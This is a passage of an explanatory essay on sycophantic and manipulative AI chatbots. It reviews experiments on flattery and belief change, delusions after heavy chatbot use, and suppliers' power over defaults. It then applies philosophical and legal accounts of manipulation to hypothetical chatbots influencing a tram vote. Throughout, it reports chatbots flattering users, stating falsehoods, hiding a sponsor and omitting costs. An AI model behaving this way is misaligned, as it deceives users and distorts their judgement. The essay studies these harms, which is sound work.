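Sycophancy is an unusual kind of influence because it supports the user's own position. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models said, on average, that the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

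The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those given the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people and reach the same conclusion.

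The effect on political opinions is similar. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the validation, but the one-sided choice of facts changed their attitudes. They still considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased.

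*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how one-sided evidence can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose Maya has to work out a rule about sets of three numbers, and the first example is 2-4-6. She thinks the rule is equally likely to be "numbers going up in twos" or "any even numbers". Suppose also that only one in ten random sets of even numbers goes up in twos.

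Maya tells the chatbot that she suspects the first rule, and it offers 8-10-12. If she takes this for a random example, her confidence should rise from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. A second such example should raise it to 99%. But the chatbot picked the numbers to fit her guess, and it could have done so under either rule, so she has learned nothing about which rule is true. If the true rule was "any even numbers", two random examples would have exposed her mistake 99 times out of 100.

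Batista and Griffiths tried this on 557 people using GPT-5.1. The true rule was "all even numbers". Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the AI chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Its own choice, without instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

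Without special instructions, the chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm people's guesses. This may have been because language models tend to produce likely continuations, and 8-10-12 is a likely continuation of 2-4-6, rather than because of a tendency to please people. The effect on the participant would be the same either way. But this was a five-minute number game with nothing at stake, and people usually have other evidence about their politics or marriage.

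### Sycophantic advice against no advice

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

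The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions that had a right answer. Making it more sycophantic weakened the moderating effect but didn't leave people more polarised than those with no chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people apart.

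Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they compared the sycophantic AI with. A sycophantic chatbot can be a worse adviser than a frank one and still be better than none. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic AI did worse than one that didn't take the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no adviser and found that the chatbot helped on average, probably because even a biased adviser mentions things people hadn't thought of.

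This is less comforting for personal quarrels. A chatbot can give a user plenty of information about investment that she doesn't have. But all its information about her argument with her sister comes from the user herself, so it can offer little that could outweigh the effect of agreeing with her.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions after talking to sycophantic, ordinary or "objective" versions of a GPT-5.4 model. The objective version, which put accuracy above agreement, was more likely to reduce their confidence. With only 200 people across four versions, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on opinions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version stayed accurate 82% of the time and the ordinary one 60%. But participants found the objective version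 less respectful and less satisfying, which might make companies hesitate to make chatbots franker.

Users don't seem to want unlimited flattery, though. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study liked the sycophantic versions no better than the ordinary one, and those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Ordinary chatbots may already agree with people about as much as they want.

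In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. This fits a warning by Cheng and colleagues that people rate agreeable answers more highly, so training on those ratings will make chatbots more agreeable.

### Delusions after intensive use

Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) describes cases reported by clinicians and journalists, in which people came to believe that reality is a simulation, that they have a special mission, or that the chatbot is a conscious being who loves them. Most of them did not have the hallucinations or disordered thinking typical of schizophrenia. Many had a history of mood problems, isolation, insomnia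 or signs of psychosis, and some were taking stimulants or drugs that act on dopamine.

Morrin and colleagues presume that this is rare, but say that no epidemiological studies exist. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. Among 900 million users, that would be 630,000 people. But the estimate includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how many became ill because of ChatGPT.

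Causation is also hard to establish in individual cases. Suppose a man sleeps three hours a night for a month, talks to a chatbot until dawn, and comes to believe that he has discovered a new law of physics. The conversations may have produced the belief, or a developing manic episode may have caused the sleeplessness, the conversations and the belief. In the second case, he might have formed a similar belief without a chatbot. Reported cases are also a biased sample, since a doctor or journalist hears about the chatbot only if someone thinks it mattered.

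Morrin and colleagues conclude that in most cases the chatbot probably triggers, prolongs or shapes the delusion and isn't its only cause. Sometimes a person's conviction weakens after a short break from the chatbot, which suggests that the chatbot was helping to sustain the belief. In other cases the delusion persists. Old transcripts could also show whether the user or the chatbot first suggested the idea.

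Morrin and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because a chatbot's memory, warmth and agreement can all make people trust it more, even if it has become no more reliable. Memory, for instance, lets it return to an idea from last week, which can make the idea seem to be gaining support. The more reliable people think a source is, the more weight they give its claims. If Leila gives her existing belief four times the weight of the chatbot's claim, her belief moves a fifth of the way towards the claim. If she comes to weigh them equally, it moves halfway.

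This is plausible but largely untested. Cheng and colleagues' study supports part of it, because participants trusted the sycophantic AI more, but Naveed and Fain found no such increase over an ordinary chatbot. UNU's *the echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical proof by Kartik Chandra and colleagues that a sycophantic chatbot could drive even a perfectly rational person to delusion. The proof shows that this is possible under its assumptions, but not how often it happens.

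### Small averages and rare disasters

None of the experiments above could have detected the delusions. If intensive use caused delusions in one in 10,000 users, an experiment with 2,000 participants would probably include no cases, and ethical researchers wouldn't keep participants talking until dawn for a month. Among 900 million users, the same rate would produce 90,000 cases. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that chatbots moderate people's choices on average is therefore compatible with severe harm to a small fraction of users.

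Even a large number of distressing case reports wouldn't show that chatbots are distorting the typical user's beliefs, because the people in them differ from the typical user in their health, their sleep and how long they spend talking to chatbots.

The delusions show that some people's beliefs are not at all resilient under these conditions. But no one at OpenAI wanted the sleepless man to believe in his new law of physics, and the chatbot may only have elaborated on what he told it. His case is more like those of Cameron's patients in Montreal than like successful indoctrination, because his mind suffered damage without anyone gaining control over what he believed.

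### The power to set defaults

A campaign can use a chatbot to persuade people one at a time, but its opponents can do the same. If each side's chatbot moves its listeners by 3 points in opposite directions, the effects roughly cancel. By contrast, the company that supplies a widely used chatbot chooses the default behaviour for every user at once, and if that behaviour is slanted, there is no opposing slant within the same product to offset it.

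The supplier also decides what the system will argue. ChatGPT tends not to recommend candidates, presumably because OpenAI chose this, and OpenAI could reverse it for everyone in a single update. After xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, to allow "politically incorrect" claims, Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts on X. A supplier could also make a much less visible change, such as instructing its chatbot to use the covert persuasion that Kalla tested over eight weeks.

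Suppliers can also see the results. Morrin and colleagues imagine a company that makes its assistant more optimistic and consoling throughout one country during a recession. This might relieve distress, or it might make people less inclined to protest about things that deserve it. The company could watch the mood of millions of conversations change within days, while outsiders would struggle to separate the update's effects from everything else going on. The Princeton researchers needed 160 volunteers and four copies of every answer even for a much simpler question.

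Social media provides a precedent. In 2012 Facebook made the news feeds of 689,003 users slightly more positive or negative, and what those users posted changed in the same direction. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Facebook and Instagram changed how posts were ranked. This greatly altered what people saw but had only modest short-term effects on their attitudes. Controlling what people see therefore does not guarantee control over what they believe. The GPT-4o update suggests another limit on suppliers' control, since they may not foresee what their own changes will do.

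Chatbot companies also lack the monopoly on information that makes state schooling and censorship effective. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can try another, read a newspaper or ask a friend. These alternatives protect people best against a fault that only one company has. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that, on average, they were about as sycophantic as the one in their experiment. A user who switched would therefore often get another chatbot that agrees with her.

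Users also have to notice that something is wrong before they switch. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for leaving an AI system to form and maintain one's beliefs. Someone who does this has little reason to seek a second opinion, and her own conversations don't show her what the chatbot tells other people or what it would have told her before the last update.

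## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

A right against all outside influence on belief would forbid chemistry lessons, so defenders of normative inviolability have to say which kinds of influence they rule out. They usually rule out coercion and manipulation but allow persuasion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often say that manipulation influences people without their full awareness or understanding, while honest argument leads them to authentically endorse their new beliefs.

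This distinction is easy to apply to a con trick, but harder to apply to a chatbot. Suppose Nadia's town is about to vote on building a tram line, and she hasn't made up her mind. She might come across any of these AI systems:

- The true flood is a chatbot that a campaign has trained to persuade people. It says openly that it wants her vote, then makes 37 claims in 14 minutes. All of them are true, but she has no time to check them.
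- The mixed flood is just as fast and just as open about its aim, but about three in ten of its claims are false. The campaign never asked it to lie.
- The hidden advocate doesn't mention that the campaign runs it. Its arguments are sound, it gives her time to think, and it admits what the other side gets right.
- The companion is an AI friend with no position on trams and no aim of changing her mind about anything. When she says she is starting to dislike the plan, it praises her for seeing what others have missed.
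- The summary condenses a consultant's report that she has no time to read. The system's owner favours the tram and has told the system to stress the benefits. Every sentence is accurate, but the summary leaves out the chapter on costs.

### Five accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out that most of what people call manipulation doesn't bypass reason, although the idea that it does is popular. Subliminal advertising would bypass reason if it worked as well as people imagine, because a message too brief to notice could make someone buy a drink without thinking about it. But a teenager who smokes because his friends would otherwise mock him has thought about it and decided that he would rather smoke than lose them. We could define manipulation as any non-rational influence, but that would include pictures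 of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) adds that people accept much of what others tell them without consciously deliberating, and that this is rarely manipulation.

Another idea is that manipulation is trickery. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on what matters less. This explains why Iago's treatment of Othello is manipulation, since he gives him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. It doesn't explain how nagging could be, because a girl who asks for a phone forty times a day tricks nobody, and her parents may give in with an accurate view of the situation. Noggle replied in 2025 that such pressure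 also induces a mistake, because the parents act against their better judgement. That may be true of some parents, but others may correctly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's theory as one that focuses on the influencer. That focus creates a problem when the influencer is a sincere fanatic. A man who terrifies his children about demons, and believes that terror is the right response to demons, isn't trying to make their emotions fall short of any standard he accepts, so the theory wouldn't count him as manipulating them.

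Some philosophers think of manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with her. Iago is a counterexample, because he manipulates Othello without penalizing him for trusting his wife. Most defenders of this idea accept such cases and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

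*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. This fits framing effects and a lot of advertising, but manipulation may not need to be hidden. An estate agent can bake cookies before a viewing so that the house smells like home, and buyers may feel the pull even if they know why he did it. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation has to be hidden, then exposing it ends it, which invites us to tell victims to be more alert when we should be regulating the manipulators.

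Klenk himself argues that manipulators are indifferent to reasons. They choose a method because it works, not because it shows the other person good reasons. A fraudster who texts a parent while pretending to be their child in distress would be willing to use an honest method if it made as much money. *Rethinking Manipulation* applies this view to people who share fake news to show which group they belong to.

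But a job applicant who wears a suit because suits get people hired has also chosen what works, and a suit is weak evidence of how well he would do the job. Klenk himself treats dressing up for an interview as innocent when he criticises a rival theory. Klenk could reply that the suit shows the employer that the applicant takes the job seriously, but the applicant may not care whether it does.

### Harmful process and harmful outcome

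People who build and test chatbots need a definition they can apply to text. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, offer one in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI system's output counts as either only if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade people's decision-making. The definition depends on the output's likely effect and doesn't mention intent.

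El-Sayed and colleagues admit that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame his client about her body in the same session.

They also distinguish process harm, which comes from the way someone influences a person, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. Outcome harm can occur without process harm, as when an AI system uses sound evidence to persuade a man to eat more healthily and he then develops an eating disorder. For the reverse, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. If a friend manipulates her into staying away, the outcome is good, but an honest way of helping her would have been better. Many philosophers conclude that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always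 counts against an action but other reasons can outweigh it.

A right against manipulation mainly concerns how a person is influenced. If someone lies to Nadia to make her support the tram, he wrongs her even if the tram is an excellent idea. It is less clear that a failed attempt harms her. If she sees through a guilt trip and laughs at it, the attempt was disrespectful, but it doesn't seem to have impaired her judgement.

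Philosophers disagree about what makes some manipulation wrong. Sarah Buss argues that the wrong has little to do with autonomy, because the victim still makes her own choice. Massimo Renzo sees the victim's part in the choice as the problem, because a manipulator relies on her reasoning and uses it for his own ends. Renzo's account fits much of the evidence about propaganda and censorship, in which people reasoned sensibly from what others had allowed them to see. It also means that defenders of normative inviolability have to broaden their claim. If the claim forbids only overriding a person's judgement, it permits most manipulation, which exploits that judgement without overriding it.

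In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured a model's use of manipulative tactics separately from its effect on people. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who discussed public policy, finance or health with it. The researchers either told the model to use particular manipulative tactics or only gave it a hidden goal. The model could manipulate when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how often it succeeded.

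One reason may be that the measure of success includes people who were convinced by honest arguments. A test therefore has to examine tactics as well as changed minds to distinguish a manipulator from a good teacher, since counting tactics alone doesn't show how many people they worked on.

### Verdicts on the five cases

The table applies these writers' definitions to Nadia, a case none of them discusses, so some of the verdicts are debatable. It leaves out the pressure account. On that account, none of the five systems manipulates her, because she would lose nothing by disagreeing with any of them.

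| Is Nadia manipulated? | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Hidden influence | Indifference | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flood | Only if the quantity alone convinces her | No | No | Yes | Only if she can't follow it |
| Mixed flood | Only if the quantity alone convinces her | No, if nobody means to mislead her | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden advocate | No | Only if it poses as neutral | Depends on what has to be hidden | No | Probably |
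| Companion | Yes, if the praise convinces her | No | No, since nobody targets her | Depends on what the praise is for | Probably |
| Summary | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of the accounts handle the mixed flood badly, though it should be an easy case because it leads Nadia to believe falsehoods. On the bypassing account, the two floods are alike, because Nadia still reasons from the claims she is given even when they are false. The trickery account requires someone to be trying to mislead her, but experiments suggest that inaccurate claims can be a by-product of training or instructing a system to persuade.

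El-Sayed and colleagues say in a footnote that arguing with someone in technical language she can't understand is manipulation masked as rational persuasion. The extreme speed of the true flood could have the same effect. But Nadia may understand all 37 claims and only be unable to verify them, as when she listens to her doctor. A high density of claims is therefore not enough to make the chatbot manipulative. How it selected the claims matters more. If they fairly represent the evidence, she has learned a lot in 14 minutes. If the chatbot picked them only because they win votes, the true flood has the same fault as the summary, and the speed makes it harder for her to ask what is missing.

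Every summary leaves something out, so omission alone can't make one manipulative either. The tram summary is manipulative because Nadia would obviously want to know the cost before voting, and the owner had it left out for that reason. If the summary had left out the chapter on platform paving instead, she would have no complaint.

El-Sayed and colleagues rank deception and lack of transparency among the mechanisms most likely to cause harm, which suggests that they would object to the hidden advocate. Akbulut and colleagues say explicitly that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. Nadia has a complaint, since people reasonably listen to an advocate more sceptically than to a neutral adviser. But her complaint is fairly small if the arguments still hold up once she knows who paid for them. She would learn more about trams from the hidden advocate than from the mixed flood, even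 though only the flood's goal was disclosed to her.

Some philosophers have concluded that no definition will cover everything people call manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we should instead ask which feature of an influence prompted the accusation, and whether that feature is objectionable. This approach works well in Nadia's case, where the objectionable features are false claims, missing costs, an undisclosed sponsor and praise she hasn't earned.

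Klenk complains that mixed definitions like this make it harder to design a single remedy, because a disclaimer helps only against hidden influence. He is right about the disclaimer, but the difficulty seems to come from the problem itself, not the definition. A "paid for by the tram campaign" label would deal with the hidden advocate but do nothing about the mixed flood.

### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

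The companion has no aim, so it is hard to say who is manipulating Nadia, if anyone is. Even among humans, manipulation may not require a plan. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how you get them to do it. Kate Manne describes a woman who makes her neglectful relatives feel guilty by sending them extravagant gifts. Manne thinks this is manipulative even though the woman never consciously intends it.

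Companies use automated tests that show different versions of a web page to different visitors and keep whichever sells more. The winning version may trap or mislead people even though nobody chose it for that reason.

A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intention covers too much. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes Daniel, in whom another person triggers a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The desire bypasses his reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him.

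Another option is to identify something in the machine that can stand in for human intention. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. The paper distinguishes this from an incentive, which exists whenever a behaviour would earn the system more reward in training, whether or not the system ever learns that behaviour.

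On this view, one sign of intention is that the system changes its behaviour when the old behaviour stops working. Suppose Nadia gets bored with praise. If the companion starts acting hurt, or does whatever else keeps her talking, it behaves like something pursuing her attention. If it goes on praising her as she loses interest, the praise is probably a habit left over from training. Researchers could run this test without settling whether the companion has a mind, though they would need many conversations to rule out chance.

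Klenk's account also has a version for machines, based on what a feature is for. If the companion flatters people because its training rewarded whatever they rated highly, the flattery's function is to please them rather than to show them reasons, so on his view the system works manipulatively.

We could also look for the intention in the people behind the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring it from the designer, the product, the user or the foreseeable effects. Its example is Replika, a companion app whose maker advertised an "actual emotional connection". Such advertising shows that somebody intended Nadia to grow attached to her companion, but not that anybody intended her to oppose a tram.

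Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, thinks "manipulation" is the wrong word for much of what algorithms do on social media, because the standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or attitude that often isn't there. This is a good point, but Nadia could still have a complaint, because the companion could be damaging her judgement even if nobody intended it or was careless. Whether someone deserves blame for her overconfidence is a separate question, which does depend on what they intended or were careless about.

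The two questions also become harder to separate over time. The first company to release a flattering chatbot may not have known how flattery affects people's judgement. Researchers have since published experiments on this effect, and OpenAI has had to withdraw an update because it was too flattering. A company that knows about the effect and keeps the flattery because users like it is reckless in Baron's sense, even if it has no opinion on the subjects they discuss with the chatbot.

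### Good reasons from a much stronger persuader

Suppose an AI system avoids all these faults. It tells Nadia who runs it, says only true things and gives only good reasons, but it argues far better than anyone she has met. On the traditional view, it can't wrong her by persuading her this way. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal of a discussion in which there is "no force except that of the better argument". Few people would say that a Nobel laureate wrongs her students by being unusually convincing about chemistry, and it would be strange to ask the laureate to argue less well.

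Persuasion can be wrong even when it isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has asked him to stop. He wrongs her by ignoring her refusal, whether his arguments are good or bad. A person who does this eventually gets tired, but a chatbot can send a new and excellent argument every morning for a year.

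A more serious worry is that a set of good reasons can still mislead. There are usually true and relevant points on both sides of a question like the tram, so a strong enough persuader could move Nadia towards the tram or away from it by choosing which ones to tell her. The chatbots in the 2024 election experiment did something like this for both candidates, and the problem would have remained even if all their claims had been true. Nadia could end up with an opinion that she can defend with true statements but that depends on who hired the persuader rather than on whether the tram is a good idea.

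Lawyers in court also argue for whoever hires them, and few people think this wrongs the jury. But a jury hears lawyers of roughly similar ability on both sides, and a judge can stop either of them. If Nadia hears one brilliant advocate and nobody of similar ability on the other side, her conclusion may be poorly supported even if each of her reasons is good.

So superior skill doesn't by itself wrong Nadia, but it makes the condition of giving "only good reasons" much more demanding. A weak persuader who leaves something out probably does little damage, because Nadia will think of it herself or hear it from a neighbour. A very strong persuader has to make sure that its reasons together give a fair picture, and that she can examine them.

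To help test whether the persuader wants her to see the reasons, Nadia can ask it to slow down, show its sources and make the best case against the tram. If it does, it has no good reason to refuse, though it might lose much of its advantage, as AI systems did when researchers limited them to the length and speed of human debaters.

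## What the right to freedom of thought protects

A chatbot that misleads Nadia about the tram may wrong her without violating her human rights. International law protects an inner sphere of thought and belief, which lawyers call the *forum internum*. They largely agree that this protection has no exceptions but disagree about what it protects people from.

### Inner and outer freedom

Under Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), everyone has the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Unlike the Declaration, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) is a treaty, and its Article 18 repeats this right in more detail. The Covenant prohibits coercion that would impair someone's freedom to have or adopt the religion or belief of their choice. States may restrict how people *manifest* a religion or belief, meaning how they worship, practise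 or teach it, but only by law and only where necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors how states apply the Covenant, gave the standard interpretation of this article in *General comment No. 22* (1993). It concluded that the article allows no limits on having a belief, even in a national emergency, and that nobody may force people to reveal what they think. It also held that the right covers thought on all matters, so the right protects Nadia's opinion about trams as well as her religion.

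A right is absolute if no competing interest can justify interfering with it. Suppose a sect holds drumming processions at midnight. If the city bans them, it restricts how the sect manifests its beliefs, and a court would weigh the members' freedom against the neighbours' sleep. If the city instead made members renounce their doctrine to keep their jobs, it would lose even if the doctrine was false and dangerous, because the right to hold a belief is absolute. The state may stop a man from attacking a neighbour he thinks poisoned the well, but it may not coerce him into giving up the belief.

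Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) also allows limits only on manifesting a religion or belief. It is a little weaker in emergencies, because it isn't on the Convention's list of rights that states may never suspend. This probably matters little in practice, since a government would struggle to show that an emergency required it to change what people think. The American Convention on Human Rights combines thought and expression in a single right, and Shaheed notes that freedom of thought doesn't seem to be absolute there.

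### Why courts have said so little

More than 100 national constitutions recognise freedom of thought, but Shaheed found in 2021 that international courts and committees hardly ever relied on it. He counted one possible exception at the UN committee, *Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003), which concerned a prisoner whom South Korea had kept in solitary confinement for 13 years. The authorities offered better treatment and a chance of parole to prisoners who renounced communism, but Kang refused to do so. The committee found a breach of Article 18, although its reasoning dealt more with expressing beliefs than with holding them.

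Courts can usually decide such cases on easier grounds. In *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999), Catalan police had taken members of a suspected sect to a hotel and handed them over to their families, who kept them there for ten days of deprogramming. The European Court of Human Rights found that the confinement violated the members' right to liberty, and then saw no need to consider their freedom of thought and religion, even though the deprogramming looks like a plain attack on the forum internum. The UN committee has twice done much the same after finding a breach of free expression. It is much easier to prove that someone was locked in a hotel room than to prove what happened to their beliefs there, as the long dispute over brainwashing shows.

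O'Callaghan and colleagues explained this partly by saying that lawyers found violations hard to imagine. In *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief on AI, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR) similarly says that the protection seemed so self-evident that it didn't appear to need a definition. But ODIHR says the people who drafted the Universal Declaration, just after the Second World War, were well aware of how states could threaten this freedom. Shaheed reports that they regarded the suppression of scientists, dissidents and free thinkers as typical violations.

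The drafters therefore can't have thought the right was impossible to violate. Lawyers may have doubted that anyone could alter a thought from outside. That would explain why nobody defined wrongful alteration, but not why courts also gave little attention to punishment for thoughts, which everyone knew was possible. A better explanation for that is that courts could rely on other rights.

### Proposals for its content

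Shaheed proposed that the right has four parts: freedom not to reveal one's thoughts, freedom from punishment for them, protection from "impermissible alteration" of them, and a duty on states to create conditions in which people can think freely. The protection from alteration is the part most relevant to AI persuasion. He would apply it to coercion, direct modification of the brain, and manipulation, which he would identify case by case.

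In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), the German legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz and his co-author Reinhard Merkel distinguish interventions that act directly on the brain from those that work through perception. They consider direct interventions much harder to justify. On this view, slipping a drug into Nadia's tea to change her opinion is presumed wrong, while giving her a speech is presumed acceptable. But the speech can still be wrong, for instance if it is deceptive.

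Simon McCarthy-Jones, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, argues in *The Autonomous Mind* (2019) that the right should secure people's control over their attention and reasoning. He would extend it to diaries and internet searches, because people use them to think. This would give search histories absolute protection, so police investigating a murder could never read a suspect's searches, even with a warrant. Shaheed warns that such protection would cause complications in the justice system, and points out that privacy law already gives these records qualified protection.

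In 2024, the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre and Aaron Shull proposed a legal test, which ODIHR reproduces. A court would consider how common a practice is, whether people know about it and understand its effects, and whether it is designed to bypass reason. It would also consider how intense and prolonged the exposure is, whether the practice targets people's biases or vulnerabilities, whether there is an imbalance of power, and whether people can actually say no.

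This test is inconclusive for the mixed flood, the chatbot that openly seeks Nadia's vote but gets about three in ten of its claims wrong. The campaign can use it on the whole town, it has far more information than she does, and she probably doesn't realise how strongly a long run of claims affects people. But the chatbot states its aim and doesn't target her weaknesses, and she can close the window whenever she likes. None of the factors directly covers whether its claims are true, which seems a serious omission.

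ODIHR adopts Shaheed's division of the right into four parts, and most of its recommendations concern the conditions for free thought. It urges states to require human rights impact assessments for AI, teach critical thinking and protect independent media. It doesn't settle when interference with a mind requires absolute protection and when the qualified protection of privacy law is enough.

### Too broad or too narrow

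The scope of an absolute right is unusually important because everything that counts as interference is unlawful. If a court defines interference too broadly, it cannot correct the mistake later by permitting interference that is justified, as it can with a qualified right.

If the right forbade all influence that people hadn't agreed to, it would outlaw billboards, street preaching and the Sun's coverage of Europe. The Covenant's drafters wanted to avoid this, and Shaheed quotes their view that coercion "should not be construed as applying to moral or intellectual persuasion". But a right against only threats, force and direct interference with the brain would cover O'Brien's machines and Kang's prison, and would not protect Nadia from any of her chatbots, because they only talk to her.

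Tests with several factors are meant to avoid both results. But a judge who considers power, harm and consent together is weighing them against each other, which an absolute right was supposed to rule out. She does this when deciding whether there was an interference, rather than when deciding whether it was justified.

Courts already set a threshold for inhuman treatment, which the law also forbids absolutely. They consider how severe the treatment was, how long it lasted and how vulnerable the victim was. But nobody has a legitimate interest in mistreating prisoners, even mildly, whereas campaigns, churches and newspapers are entitled to try to change people's minds. A threshold for persuasion will therefore be more controversial.

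The European Court of Human Rights has set limits of this kind for preaching. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), it ruled that Greece had violated the religious freedom of a Jehovah's Witness by convicting him of proselytism after he visited the wife of an Orthodox cantor. The court accepted that states may act against improper proselytism, such as putting pressure on people in distress, but found that Greece hadn't shown that he had done anything improper. In *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the court upheld the convictions of Pentecostal air force officers for trying to convert airmen under their command, who couldn't easily walk away from a superior officer, but not their convictions for preaching to civilians.

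In both cases, the court treated the preacher's freedom as qualified and asked whether the state had good reason to limit it. It could therefore protect the airmen without defining their absolute right. The same approach could justify some limits on AI persuasion. But the reasoning in *Larissis* wouldn't help Nadia much, because she can stop talking to a chatbot.

### Speakers and listeners

O'Callaghan and colleagues worried that a listener's absolute right would always defeat a speaker's qualified right. This would follow if the absolute rule bound speakers directly, but human rights treaties mainly bind states. A state may never coerce anyone's thoughts itself. It also has to protect people from companies and campaigns, but courts usually interpret such duties as requiring reasonable measures. The state has to respect freedom of expression while taking those measures, so a speaker wouldn't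 automatically lose.

Regulating persuasion still carries a practical danger, because the government has to decide which persuasion is improper, and it is itself a powerful persuader with an interest in the answer. Some people Shaheed consulted warned that governments might use a duty to protect free thought as an excuse to control the media or run re-education campaigns. Chinese censors, for example, could say they block foreign news sites to protect students from manipulation.

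Restricting speech can also limit listeners' freedom. The Covenant protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to spread it, and Nadia may want to hear the best case for the tram that any AI system can make. People also work out what they think by reading and talking, so restrictions on speech can damage the thinking they are supposed to protect. Responding to Shaheed's report, the Nordic and Baltic governments said in the *Nordic-Baltic Statement on freedom of religion and belief* (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) that freedom of thought was especially poorly understood where it meets freedom of expression.

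These objections are strong against a rule that limits how convincing a speaker may be or which opinions a chatbot may defend, but much weaker against a rule that bars a campaign from posing as a neutral adviser. That rule still lets Nadia hear every argument for the tram, and it gives her more information to judge them by.

### What the EU's AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act contains two bans on manipulation by AI, which have applied since February 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all four of these conditions are met:

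1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This can be the company that makes a chatbot or the campaign that deploys it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
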